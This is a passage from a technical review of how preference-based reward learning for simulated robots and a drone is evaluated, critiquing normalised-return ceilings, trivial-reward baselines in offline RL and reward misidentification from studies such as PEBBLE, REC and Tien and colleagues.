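Metcalf and colleagues wanted to reduce the number of labels, or answered queries, that a robot needs. They also trained part of the reward network to predict the next state from the current state and action, using all of the robot's experience and not only the labelled clips. This was meant to make the network give similar rewards to actions with similar results, even if no teacher had compared them. They tried two versions of the prediction task, "distillation" and "contrastive". In the contrastive version, the network has to pick out the true next state from a set of candidates.

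Added to PEBBLE, with a scripted teacher that made no mistakes and ten runs per setting, the method gave these normalised returns, averaged over training:

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | With distillation | With contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 50 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Walker | 500 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Four-legged robot | 50 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Four-legged robot | 500 | 0.56 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
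| Cheetah | 50 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Cheetah | 500 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Pressing a button | 2,500 | 0.37 | failed | 0.49 |
| Pressing a button | 10,000 | 0.66 | failed | 0.65 |
| Sweeping into a hole | 2,500 | 0.15 | failed | 0.21 |
| Sweeping into a hole | 10,000 | 0.28 | failed | 0.47 |

With 50 labels, the paper's abstract reports 83% of the ceiling on the four-legged robot and 66% on the walker, against 38% and 21% for PEBBLE. The main results table gives 0.31 for the contrastive version on the four-legged robot and lists 0.83 for a rival method, but the full results in the appendix match the abstract, so this looks like a misprint. The distillation version failed on the robot-arm tasks because successive states there are so similar that the network learned to represent them all the same way.

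The gains with 50 labels are large. The table only partly supports the abstract's other claim, that 50 labels now perform as well as 500. The claim holds for the four-legged robot, where 50 labels reach 0.83, well above PEBBLE's 0.56 with 500. On the walker, 0.66 is below PEBBLE's 0.74, though the difference could be due to chance. The gap is larger on the cheetah, at 0.70 against PEBBLE's 0.86.

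The walker's percentages should also be measured from the score for standing still. A walker that stood still would score at least 0.17 on this measure throughout training, so PEBBLE's 0.21 is hardly better. If the reference policy had earned the maximum throughout, counting standing still as zero would turn 21% and 66% into about 5% and 59%, a larger improvement than the usual scale shows.

The four-legged robot's figure of 1.10, which rises to 1.3 with 2,000 labels, may only mean that the policy learned faster, because the measure averages over all of training. It is not necessarily another case of a learned reward beating the expert reward.

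The measure itself seems unstable in some of the appendix results. Metcalf and colleagues also added the contrastive version to Preference PPO and tested it on the four-legged robot with a teacher that sometimes chose the worse clip. With 50, 100, 200, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 labels, the normalised returns were 1.1, 0.53, 1.2, 1.5, 0.56 and 1.6. Adding labels can't plausibly have alternated between hurting and helping performance, and the reported variation between runs is too small to explain the swings. Small early returns in the denominator could have caused them, but this can't be confirmed from the averages alone.

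Comparing ratios across methods is also risky. On the walker with 50 labels, Preference PPO's ratio was 0.51 and PEBBLE's was 0.21, yet the same paper describes Preference PPO as the poorer performer. This is probably because PPO learns slowly from the expert reward, which gives Preference PPO a lower ceiling.

### A drone that flies loops

Merk and colleagues trained a small quadrotor to fly powerloops, continuous vertical circles in which the drone turns upside down at the top. They wrote an expert reward for the task, which they call the shaped reward. It has three terms:

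$$r = 0.5\,v - 3\,d - \sum_i \gamma_i\left(|c_i| + c_i^2\right)$$

Here $v$ is the drone's speed along the direction of the target circle, up to a maximum, and $d$ is its distance from the vertical plane in which the circle lies. Each $c_i$ is the rapidly changing part of one of the drone's commands, which the last term penalises because jerky commands strain the hardware. The weight $\gamma_i$ is 0.008 for commands to rotate and 0.0001 for thrust. Drifting 10 centimetres out of the plane reduces the reward by 0.3 per step, as much as 0.6 m/s of speed adds. The formula has no term for whether the loop is round or the right size.

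The reference policy trained on this reward with PPO. The other policies learned from 1,000 comparisons of clips lasting 1.25 seconds. Besides Preference PPO, Merk and colleagues tested a new method called REC, which uses five reward networks and treats their disagreement as uncertainty. For each clip, it works out the networks' average total reward, $\mu$, and a measure of spread, $\sigma$. It then replaces the Bradley–Terry formula with

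$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below $x$. If the totals are 3 and 2, Bradley–Terry always gives 73%. REC gives 92% when both spreads are 0.5 but only 64% when both are 2, so it makes cautious predictions where the networks disagree. REC also pays the drone a bonus for reaching states on which the networks disagree, and before each refit it resets the network that did worst on the newest answers.

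The following are the best returns during training, with a scripted teacher and three runs per method. The walker is from the Control Suite.

| Method | Drone | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| PPO on the expert reward | 432.4 ± 190.8 | 930.7 ± 12.0 |
| Preference PPO | 238.9 ± 157.5 | 719.0 ± 9.3 |
| … with uncertainty in the formula | 281.0 ± 187.4 | 777.5 ± 66.2 |
| … and the exploration bonus | 153.9 ± 174.2 | 829.4 ± 55.5 |
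| … and resets (REC) | 382.4 ± 80.8 | 815.1 ± 43.3 |

In the abstract, Merk and colleagues report the drone results as 88.4% of the expert reward's performance for REC and 55.2% for Preference PPO.

### How much the 88.4% can bear

The numbers after the ± signs are standard deviations between runs. Dividing them by the square root of three gives standard errors of about 110 for the reference policy and 47 for REC. The gap between the two methods is 50 points, with a standard error of about 120. With so few runs, a 95% interval for the gap extends roughly 400 points in either direction, so REC could be far below the ceiling or far above it. If runs vary this much, it would take about 70 runs of each method to distinguish a 50-point gap from zero.

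REC's 143.5-point lead over Preference PPO has a standard error of about 102, so it could also be due to chance. So could the smaller spread between REC's runs, which Merk and colleagues take as a sign of more reliable training. With only three runs per method, chance would be an unlikely explanation only if one method's standard deviation were at least about six times the other's.

On the walker, REC reached 815.1 against a ceiling of 930.7, or 87.6%, almost the same percentage as on the drone. But the evidence of a shortfall is much stronger on the walker: the gap is 116 points with a standard error of 26, so REC very probably falls short.

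The drone's ceiling is also well below what PPO achieved with the same reward in at least one run. The ceiling is an average of 432.4 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 190.8, so at least one run must have scored about 540 or more. REC's average is at most 71% of that run's score.

The variation probably comes from runs in which the drone never learned to loop. Merk and colleagues report that agents often fail to get beyond an initial half-flip. Suppose a run scores 500 if the drone learns to loop and 100 if it gets stuck. A method that succeeds in two runs out of three averages 367, and one that succeeds in only one averages 233, or 64% as much, even though the successful drones fly equally well under both methods. A percentage of the ceiling can therefore measure how often training works, though a reader would take it to describe how well the drone flies.

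Flights with a real 220-gram drone fit this reading. Merk and colleagues transferred four policies from the simulator without further training: the reference policy, Preference PPO, REC with scripted answers, and REC with human answers. All four flew continuous powerloops, including the one whose method reached only 55.2% of the ceiling. For each method trained on the expert reward or scripted answers, they flew the highest-scoring checkpoint, whereas the percentages are averages over all three runs.

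A drone that hovers motionless in the right plane earns exactly 0, so 0 is a sensible baseline. A random policy would probably drift or crash and earn less. If it earned −500, measuring from that score instead of 0 would raise 88.4% and 55.2% to 95% and 79%, and REC's advantage would look about half as large.

### The designer disagrees with the formula

The fourth policy learned from a person who watched simulated flights and chose the better one. The annotator saw 1,064 pairs, skipped those that were impossible to judge, and gave 1,000 usable answers. Training and labelling together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. Merk and colleagues then checked which clip the expert reward would have chosen in each pair:

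| | Person chose first clip | Person chose second clip | Person called a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reward higher for first clip | 323 | 167 | 37 |
| Expert reward higher for second clip | 196 | 238 | 39 |

Excluding ties, the person's answers matched the expert reward on 561 of 924 pairs, or 60.7%. Random answers would match about 50%. By that standard, the person reversed almost four answers in ten, compared with one in ten for B-Pref's Mistake teacher.

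The annotator had also designed the expert reward. Merk and colleagues argue that the disagreement therefore can't come from inexperience and must reflect the limits of hand-written rewards. In their view, people judge a manoeuvre as a whole, by its smoothness, timing and visual impression, which are hard to express as a reward for each step.

This is a reasonable interpretation, but the figure has other possible causes. The software chose many pairs on which its reward networks disagreed, and these are likely to be close calls, so agreement on randomly chosen pairs might be higher. The annotator may also have been inconsistent. Showing some pairs twice would have measured how often the annotator gives the same answer, which limits how well any formula could match those answers. The annotator may also have had a slight habit of picking the first clip, choosing it in 56% of the untied pairs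 in the table, while the formula favoured it in 53%.

Some of the disagreement may concern things the annotator couldn't see. Merk and colleagues note that a viewer sees the shape of a flight but not its rotation commands or energy use, and that the impression depends on the camera angle. The expert reward penalises jerky commands, which don't show on screen. Its heaviest weight is on drifting out of the plane of the loop, which would be hard to notice from a camera facing the loop. The annotator could be wrong to disagree with the expert reward on these points.

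The abstract makes a general claim that hand-crafted rewards agree with human judgement only 60.7% of the time, but that figure comes from one reward formula and one person. The paper also suggests that preference feedback lets non-experts specify new skills. Its example is a drone that learned a vertical figure-eight entirely from human preferences and then flew it in the real world. The flight is impressive, but the only annotator the paper describes is an expert.

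For this drone, 88.4% of the ceiling means that REC recovered much of one formula from 1,000 preference labels generated from that formula, with a wide margin of error. The percentage is weak evidence of how good the loops are, because the formula's designer often preferred the clip that the formula scored lower. A policy with a higher percentage could therefore look worse to the designer than one with a lower percentage. A percentage for the policy trained on the designer's own preferences might have shown whether this happened, but Merk and colleagues don't give one. They treated that experiment as having no ground-truth reward, and the annotator chose the checkpoint.

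## Tasks where a meaningless reward also reaches the ceiling

A policy can score 95% of the ceiling for reasons other than its learned reward, although researchers usually credit that reward (premise 3). To check, they can train another policy in the same way on a trivial reward, one with no information about the task, such as zero at every step. If that policy also scores 95%, the result is no evidence that the learned reward is any good. On several standard tasks, a trivial reward does about as well as the expert reward. The clearest cases come from offline reinforcement learning.

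### Learning from a fixed set of recordings

In offline reinforcement learning, the algorithm learns a policy only from a fixed dataset of recorded steps, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The robot doesn't practise during training, so the method suits robots for which trial and error would be slow or dangerous.

Preference learning also works offline, with a fixed set of recordings. The teacher compares clips from the recordings, a reward network fitted to those comparisons labels every recorded step with a reward, and an offline algorithm trains the policy on the labelled data. The reference policy trains on the same recordings, labelled with the expert reward.

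The main difficulty is estimating the value of actions that don't appear in the recordings. If an ordinary algorithm overestimates the value of a wild kick, the walker tries it, falls over, and the algorithm corrects the estimate. An offline algorithm can't try the kick, so the error would remain and training would push the policy towards the actions it overestimates most. To avoid this, offline algorithms keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour. Some mostly imitate the recorded actions, while others assign low values to unfamiliar ones, which researchers call *pessimism*. In both cases, much of the policy's behaviour comes from the recordings, whatever the reward.

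### Zero and average rewards

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested how much the reward matters on D4RL, a widely used collection of offline datasets. They replaced the expert reward at every step with zero, or with the average reward over the dataset, and trained policies with four offline algorithms. The table shows some of their results for one of these, advantage-weighted regression (AWR), averaged over three runs. "Random" recordings come from a policy that acts at random, "medium" ones from a partly trained policy and "expert" ones from a fully trained policy. In the mazes, a ball must roll to a target.

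| Recordings | Expert reward | Average reward | Zero reward | Random policy | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped maze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 | 87.3% |
| Medium maze | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 | 86.3% |
| Merging traffic, random | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 117.0 | 57.7% |
| Cheetah, random | 11.0 | −49.4 | −48.3 | −285.8 | 20.0% |
| Cheetah, medium | 4,096.0 | 3,984.4 | 3,898.3 | −285.8 | 2.5% |
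| Cheetah, expert | 467.8 | 511.1 | 493.1 | −285.8 | 0.0% |
| Hopper, medium | 1,152.1 | 1,192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 | 0.0% |

The last column measures how much performance drops without an informative reward:

$$\text{degradation} = \frac{\max(E - B,\, 0)}{E - W} \times 100\%$$

The ratio is $(E - B)/(E - W)$, where $E$ is the score with the expert reward, and $B$ and $W$ are the best and worst of the other three scores. In the U-shaped maze, it is $(104.4 - 56.5)/(104.4 - 49.5)$, or 87%. The recordings show the ball going to many different destinations, so imitating them doesn't take it to the right one. For the cheetah with medium recordings, the expert reward adds almost nothing.

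Shin and colleagues kept only tasks with a degradation of about 20% or more for their main experiments on learned rewards. Five of the 17 qualified: both mazes, merging traffic, the cheetah with random recordings, and one version of a task in which a robot arm operates objects in a kitchen. In an earlier workshop paper on the same method, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021) set the threshold at 25%, which would exclude the cheetah, at 20.0%. The cheetah's ceiling is also very low, with a return of 11 compared with the 4,096 that AWR reached on the medium recordings.

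AWR's update rule explains why a zero reward can work. The algorithm trains the policy to imitate each recorded action with weight

$$w = e^{(R - V)/\beta}$$

where $R$ is the return that followed the action in the recording, $V$ is the average return from that state, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the difference counts. If every reward is zero, $R$ and $V$ are both zero and every weight is $e^0 = 1$. The policy then imitates all the recorded actions equally, which is behaviour cloning.

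A constant reward other than zero has the same effect if all recordings have the same length, but not if some end early. Suppose the reward is 1 per step and two recordings pass through nearly the same state. In one, the hopper falls 100 steps later, and in the other it keeps going for 500 steps. Without discounting, the returns are 100 and 500, and their average is 300. With $\beta = 100$, the weights are $e^{-2}$ and $e^{2}$, so AWR imitates the longer recording about 55 times as strongly. The lengths of the recordings therefore give AWR information about hopping that the constant reward doesn't contain.

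The results fit this explanation, but with three runs per setting they are only suggestive. Hopper recordings end when the robot falls, and the average reward beat the zero reward on all five hopper datasets. Cheetah recordings all have the same length, and the average reward did better on three cheetah datasets and worse on two.

Shin and colleagues conclude that learning a reward is unnecessary when all the recordings are expert, because a trivial reward often leads to expert performance. Their results for AWR support only part of this. On the expert cheetah recordings, all three rewards led to similar scores, but the policy trained with the expert-designed reward scored only about a ninth of what it did on the medium recordings, so the trivial rewards matched a reference policy that had learned badly.

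On the hopper task, a score near the ceiling can make preference learning look more successful than it is. Shin and colleagues also trained policies on learned rewards for the medium hopper recordings and rescaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the reference policy 100. Their five ways of choosing queries scored between 89.4 and 93.6. The average reward, which requires no queries, scores $(1{,}192.8 - 18.3)/(1{,}152.1 - 18.3)$, or 103.6, on the same scale.

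### Rewards with the wrong sign

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also trained policies on misleading rewards. They compared the expert reward with zero, a random number between 0 and 1 at each step, and the expert reward multiplied by −1. They trained about 16,000 policies with five algorithms on recordings from D4RL and Meta-World. The table shows results for one algorithm, ATAC, averaged over ten runs. On D4RL's scale, a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. "Medium-replay" recordings come from many different policies, and "medium-expert" ones mix medium and expert behaviour.

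| Recordings | Behaviour cloning | Expert reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker, medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Cheetah, medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| Cheetah, expert | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

In the first row, the policy trained on the negated reward kept the hopper upright for an average of 998 steps out of 1,000, compared with 808 for the reference policy and 457 in the recordings. It did so even though the negated reward penalises the hopper for moving forward and for every step it stays upright, which would seem to make falling over at once its best option. Imitation can't explain the result, because behaviour cloning scored only 53.3.

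Li and colleagues attribute these results to a combination of pessimism and the way people collect recordings. The explanation has four steps:

1. The algorithm has no evidence about what follows an unrecorded action, so it assumes the outcome is bad.
2. A familiar action can also lead to an unfamiliar situation many steps later. The low estimate for that situation spreads back to the earlier action, and the policy learns to avoid it too.
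3. Whatever the reward, the policy therefore learns to stay within the recorded situations for as long as possible. Li and colleagues call this a "survival instinct".
4. If every way of staying within them also does the task well, the reward hardly matters.

In mathematical terms, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves

$$\max_\pi V_{\tilde r}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c(\pi) \le 0$$

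where $\tilde r$ is the reward in the dataset, right or wrong, and $c$ is 1 for any state and action missing from the data and 0 otherwise. The constraint rules out policies that leave the data, and the reward only chooses among the rest.

The negated reward penalises hopping, but it didn't make the hopper fall because ATAC can assign falling an even lower value. For training on wrong rewards, Li and colleagues removed the final steps in which the hopper or walker falls, so falling took the robot outside the data. ATAC's value estimates can go as low as twice the return from receiving the worst recorded reward forever. If the worst negated reward is −4 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, hopping forever is worth at least −400, while the estimate for leaving the data can drop to −800.

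The fourth step depends on the recordings. In the medium hopper data, a recording's score is almost proportional to its length, so staying up longer means scoring higher. The medium-replay data contain many ways of staying up, some much better than others, and the wrong rewards did clearly worse than the expert reward. The cheetah's recordings all last 1,000 steps, so length is unrelated to quality. The medium-expert data include both slow and fast running, and without the right reward, nothing steers the algorithm toward the fast running. When the data contain only expert recordings, any policy that stays close to them is good, and all the rewards did well.

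More varied recordings can therefore make the reward more important. They give the policy a wider range of behaviour to learn from when the reward is good, but also more ways to go wrong when it is bad.

Not every algorithm performed well with wrong rewards. On the medium walker recordings, conservative Q-learning (CQL) scored 81.4 with the expert reward and only 2.0 with zero reward. But Li and colleagues also trained CQL on the expert reward after removing the falls, and it scored 2.1. Removing the falls was enough to ruin the policy, so the low score with zero reward doesn't show that CQL needs an informative reward. On the medium hopper recordings, ATAC scored 88.1 with the expert reward and no falls, so the missing falls don't explain why the wrong rewards worked there.

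A more serious reservation is that Li and colleagues tuned the algorithms separately for each dataset and reward, trying up to four settings and keeping the one that scored best under the expert reward. For ATAC, the chosen degree of pessimism ranged from 0.1 to 100. Someone who had only a meaningless reward couldn't tune a policy this way. They reported results from new runs, which reduces the role of luck, but the expert reward still helped select the settings.

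### Correcting for the trivial reward

The simplest correction is to use the trivial-reward policy's score as the zero point:

$$\text{floor-corrected score} = \frac{\text{learned} - \text{trivial}}{\text{expert} - \text{trivial}}$$

Suppose that, under the same measure, the learned-reward policy scores 95, the trivial-reward policy 90 and the reference policy 100. The usual ratio is 95%, but the floor-corrected score is $(95 - 90)/(100 - 90)$, or 50%, because the learned reward produced only half of the expert reward's improvement over the trivial reward.

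Correcting for the score of a trivial reward changes little on tasks that depend on the reward. Shin and colleagues had six people teach the ball its goal in the medium maze, and the best version of their method scored 122.6, which is 91% of the reference policy's 134.6. The better of the two trivial rewards scored 34.5, so the floor-corrected score is 88%. This is good evidence that people's answers, through the learned reward, produced the result.

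The correction is unreliable when the trivial and expert rewards score almost the same. Suppose each score in the example with 95, 90 and 100 has a standard error of 2. The standard error is then about 3 percentage points for the usual ratio but about 24 for the floor-corrected score, which could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 100%. On the medium hopper recordings, the average reward scored higher than the expert reward, which makes the denominator negative and the result meaningless. Such a task can't show whether a learned reward is good, and researchers should say so instead of reporting a percentage.

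Researchers also have to choose which trivial reward to use. The strictest choice is to try several and subtract the best score, though picking the best of several noisy scores makes the floor slightly too high. Behaviour cloning, a common baseline, can't replace the trivial reward. It matches a zero reward for AWR, but on the medium hopper recordings it scored 53.3, while ATAC with a zero reward scored 94.0. A learned reward that scored 80 with ATAC there would beat behaviour cloning by a wide margin but still do worse than the zero reward.

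In PAWS (Taranovic et al., 2026), preferences raised the average success rate from 57.3% with behaviour cloning to 78.3%. Running the same offline algorithm with a trivial reward would show whether the preferences or the algorithm caused the improvement. Even if 57.3% were the right floor, the corrected score would depend on the ceiling, which is missing. The score would be 49% if a reference policy always succeeded, but 76% if it succeeded 85% of the time.

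Bai and colleagues reported that, for an ant in a maze, the policy trained on their learned reward nearly tied with the reference policy. This is strong evidence for the learned reward only if a policy trained on a trivial reward would do much worse. The results for the ball suggest that it would, provided that the ant's recordings also lead to many destinations.

### Episodes that end when the robot falls

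Similar leaks occur when a robot practises during training. Suppose a walker gets a reward of 1 at every step and the episode ends when it falls. With $\gamma = 0.99$, falling after 50 steps gives a discounted return of about 39, and staying up for 1,000 steps gives about 100. The reward is the same in every state, but training still favours staying upright because the environment ends the episode after a fall.

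A learned reward can benefit from this by accident, because its zero point is arbitrary. If the network's outputs happen to be mostly positive, the walker learns to stay up even if the network has learned nothing about posture. Training with a constant positive reward would reveal this effect, but training with a zero reward wouldn't, because every episode would then have a return of zero however long it lasted.

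Because of this leak, Christiano and colleagues replaced early endings with a penalty in their robot tasks. A policy trained on a learned reward could then learn about the penalty only through the teacher's answers. In the Atari games, they hid lost lives and the end of the game from the learning algorithm, so play appeared to be one continuous episode even though the game still restarted as usual.

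Ending episodes at success can also steer a policy towards success, even when the reward is meaningless. Li and colleagues changed Meta-World so that an episode ended when the arm completed its task, and marked the last step as final. Pessimistic algorithms treat reaching such a state as staying safely within the data forever, whereas a failed attempt stops after 500 steps and the data don't show what would follow. For inserting a peg, ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with the expert reward, 88% with a zero reward and 92% with the negated reward. But on the hand-insert task, success fell from 80% with the expert reward to 36% with a zero reward. Li and colleagues note that recordings from the original version of Meta-World, where every episode lasts 500 steps, generally wouldn't favour success in this way.

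### Is robustness to a bad reward a good thing?

Someone who needs a working robot may not care whether its performance comes from the reward or the recordings. Li and colleagues consider the robustness useful, since a pessimistic algorithm can do well if either the reward is right or the recordings favour good behaviour. It could also make training safer. They took recordings from a set of simulated safety tasks, deleted every step marked as unsafe, and trained ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. The resulting policies did about as well as those from specialised safety methods on many tasks, but badly on tasks that involved moving in a circle.

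This is a good reason to choose recordings carefully, but it doesn't make premise 3 true. If a zero reward gives the same policy, the preference queries wasted the teacher's time. Li and colleagues also warn that recordings can favour behaviour the user doesn't want, in which case even the right reward may not lead to the right behaviour.

The robustness also helps least when a user wants something that the recordings don't already show, which is when preferences are most needed. Shin and colleagues tested this with a pole on a moving cart, using 1,000 recordings of random movement, each 200 steps long. From the same recordings, they trained one policy to spin the pole clockwise and another to spin it anticlockwise. In the recordings, the pole spun in each direction for about 72 steps per recording. The trained policies spun it the right way for 128 and 190 steps.

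A zero reward can't achieve both goals, because it is the same for each and so doesn't favor either direction. Training for opposite goals on the same recordings therefore directly tests premise 3 without requiring an expert reward.

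## Accurate preference predictions, poor policies

The comparison with the expert reward is most useful when a policy scores far below the ceiling. The reference policy learned the task with the same simulator, algorithm and number of steps, so the task isn't simply too hard. Either the learned reward is wrong, or the policy trained badly on a good reward. A score near the ceiling can have more causes, and sometimes the learned reward isn't one of them.

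Researchers can try to catch a wrong reward earlier and with less work by setting aside some of the teacher's answers and measuring how often the reward network predicts them. However, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that a network can predict over 90% of these answers and still produce a robot that fails. They call this *reward misidentification*, meaning that the learned reward has a low error on new comparisons but leads to a poor policy when an algorithm optimises it.

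### Three robots and 52,326 comparisons

Tien and colleagues used three simulated tasks. In *Reacher*, a two-link arm must move its fingertip to a target. In *Feeding*, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth. In *Itch Scratching*, a robot arm scratches a spot on a person's arm.

They first trained an expert policy on the expert reward. They then recorded it with random actions mixed in, from none to all, so that the recordings ranged from skilled to useless. In the largest experiment, 324 recordings gave 52,326 pairs, and a scripted teacher compared every pair. After fitting the reward network, they trained a policy on it for a million steps. They tested the network's predictions on 1,770 pairs from 60 other recordings. The policy results are averages over three runs:

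| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Expert return, learned-reward policy | Expert return, reference policy | Success, learned-reward policy | Success, reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | −42.7 | −5.6 | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | −27.4 | 128.9 | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | −47.2 | 248.4 | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Gaps this large on all three tasks are unlikely to be due to chance, even with only three runs. The Reacher arm folded up and spun. The feeding arm moved the spoon past the patient's mouth and behind the head, and the scratching arm turned its last section in circles near the itch.

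More comparisons didn't reliably improve the policies. On Reacher, going from 780 comparisons to 52,326 raised preference-prediction accuracy from 93.9% to 96.6%, but the policy's return under the expert-designed reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7. On Feeding, the return rose from −153.0 to −27.4 but stayed far below that of a policy trained on the expert-designed reward.

### Two policies scored under two rewards

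To find out whether the reward or the policy training is at fault, researchers can score both policies under both rewards:

| | Reference policy scores higher under the expert reward | Learned-reward policy scores higher under the expert reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Learned-reward policy scores higher under the learned reward** | The learned reward is misidentified | Training on the expert reward fell short |
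| **Reference policy scores higher under the learned reward** | Training on the learned reward fell short | Both training runs fell short |

Feeding belongs in the top left cell. The policy trained on the learned reward scored 277.2 under that reward, while the reference policy scored 124.0. Under the expert reward, they scored −27.4 and 128.9. Policy training worked, since it found behaviour that earned more than twice as much learned reward as feeding the patient properly. A better algorithm would also have favoured that behaviour over proper feeding, so the fault lies in the learned reward. The same was true for Reacher and Itch Scratching.

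Tien and colleagues also report a case for the bottom left cell, a simulated cheetah whose reward network they trained on 52,326 comparisons. The learned-reward policy scored lower than the reference policy under both the expert reward (1,236.7 against 3,446.6) and the learned reward (190.6 against 816.0). Training had therefore missed a policy worth at least 625 more points of learned reward, so the low expert-reward score can't be attributed to the learned reward alone.

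The test needs a reference policy because the scale and zero point of a learned reward are arbitrary, so nobody can tell from a score of 277.2 or 190.6 alone whether training went well. The reference policy provides an example of good behaviour to score on the same scale. It has to do the task well, or its score under the learned reward is of little use, but it doesn't have to be optimal. A competent demonstration by a person could serve the same purpose.

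Even if training failed, the learned reward may also be flawed, because some third policy might run badly and still earn more than 816.0. Tien and colleagues expect that more careful training would produce a cheetah that runs well. This is plausible because the cheetah's expert reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, but only a new training run could confirm it. With 7,140 comparisons, the two cheetah policies scored 684.1 and 676.2 under the learned reward, which is too close to show whether the training or the reward was at fault.

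### How optimisation finds the errors

A simplified version of the feeding task shows how a network can predict nearly every comparison correctly and still reward the wrong behaviour. Let $x$ be the spoon's position in metres along a line through the patient's mouth, with the mouth at 0, negative values in front of the face and positive values behind it. Suppose the expert reward is $-|x|$, so closer is better, while the network has learned the reward $x$. The two rewards are identical in front of the face, where both give −0.3 at 30 centimetres and −0.1 at 10 centimetres. If every recording stays in front of the face, the network predicts every answer correctly. At 20 centimetres past the mouth, however, the expert reward is −0.2 and the learned reward is +0.2. A policy trained on the learned reward therefore moves the spoon past the best position and keeps going.

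The real network had more inputs but made this kind of error. In most recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, and the network rewarded the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth instead of the distance between them.

New test pairs don't reveal the problem because they come from the same kind of recordings as the training pairs. Training moves the policy towards whatever behaviour the network scores highest, even if the recordings contain nothing like it. Tien and colleagues traced the spinning Reacher arm to a slight correlation in the recordings between joint speed and reward, which gave speed a small positive weight in the network. This weight hardly affects which of two ordinary recordings scores higher, but when the arm spins far faster than usual, speed accounts for most of the score.

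Penalising the policy for leaving the recorded states did not help when Tien and colleagues tried it. They trained a classifier to distinguish recorded behaviour from the policy's behaviour and subtracted a penalty based on its output, at four strengths. They report that the policy exploited the combined reward even more badly, since the classifier can also make mistakes. They trained their policies with SAC and PPO, which lack the built-in restraint of pessimistic offline algorithms.

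### Irrelevant inputs, wrong labels and hidden food

Tien and colleagues tested which conditions make misidentification worse, including the number of irrelevant inputs. Reacher's network receives 13 numbers, but the expert reward depends on only five: the three coordinates of the gap between fingertip and target, and the two torques. The other eight describe joint angles, joint speeds and the target's position. Removing all eight drastically improved the policy, and performance fell almost linearly as more of them were kept.

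Removing inputs did not fix every task. It brought no clear benefit on Feeding, because the misleading input was the signed difference between spoon and mouth, which the expert reward also needs. On Itch Scratching, the robot still failed without the irrelevant inputs, but it improved greatly when the researchers added an input indicating whether it had just completed a scratch. The network could in principle have computed this from positions and forces.

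The label noise came from B-Pref's imperfect teachers. The Stoc teacher, which tends to err on close calls, mislabelled only 2.7% to 2.9% of the Reacher pairs, far fewer than the 10% that the Mistake teacher reverses. Networks trained on the answers of the Stoc and Skip teachers still produced far worse policies than those trained on perfect answers, even though they predicted new comparisons at least as well. One network with 99.5% validation accuracy led to a worse policy than another with 98.5% that was trained on less data.

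The result for Skip is surprising because this teacher did about as well as a perfect one in B-Pref. The results probably differ because B-Pref's methods kept querying the teacher about the robot's latest behaviour. With a fixed set of recordings, skipping every pair in which both recordings are poor leaves the network with few comparisons between bad and worse behaviour, and errors in the learned reward may lead the policy into states where such behaviour occurs.

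To test a partly hidden state, Tien and colleagues removed the information about the food from the feeding task:

| Policy | Expert return | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward, food visible | 126.1 | 97.3% |
| Learned reward, food hidden | −120.8 | 4.0% |
| Expert reward, food hidden | 128.9 | 99.0% |

With the food hidden, the learned-reward policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. The reference policy couldn't see the food either, but its reward still dropped whenever food fell, so it learned to hold the spoon steady. A reward network that can't see the food cannot represent what the teacher is judging. Comparing the two policies shows that the reward needs information about the food, but the robot doesn't need better sensors to feed someone. The 97.3% in the first row is far above the 60.3% in the main experiment on the same task, so scores on this task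 evidently depend a good deal on the details of the set-up.

### Queries during training

All these networks learned from recordings made before policy training began. In the method of Christiano and colleagues and in PEBBLE, the teacher instead keeps comparing clips of the current policy. If a feeding robot moves the spoon behind the patient's head, the teacher soon sees this and prefers the other clip, and the next refit lowers the reward for that movement. This probably explains much of why PEBBLE could match its reference policies on the walker and the cheetah.

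The remedy doesn't always work. In a preliminary experiment, Tien and colleagues repeatedly sampled ten episodes from the current policy, compared them with one another and with the old recordings, and then updated both the reward and the policy. After 50 rounds, the policy still did badly even though the network predicted comparisons accurately. The large number of old comparisons may have diluted the corrections from the new episodes.

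A learned reward may be wrong even when the policy trained alongside it does well. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, trained a cheetah policy and its reward together, then froze the reward and trained new policies on it from scratch. They varied the original policy's total training from one million to eight million steps, keeping the number of queries fixed. At each setting, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five new policies on each reward. Longer training gave better original policies but worse new ones.

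McKinney and colleagues suggest that a policy that improves quickly supplies mostly clips of good running. The reward network would then learn to distinguish good running from slightly better running, but learn little about the clumsy movements every new policy starts with. The original policy passed through that stage under an earlier version of the reward. A high score for that policy therefore shows that the whole procedure trained one good policy, but not that the final reward could train another.

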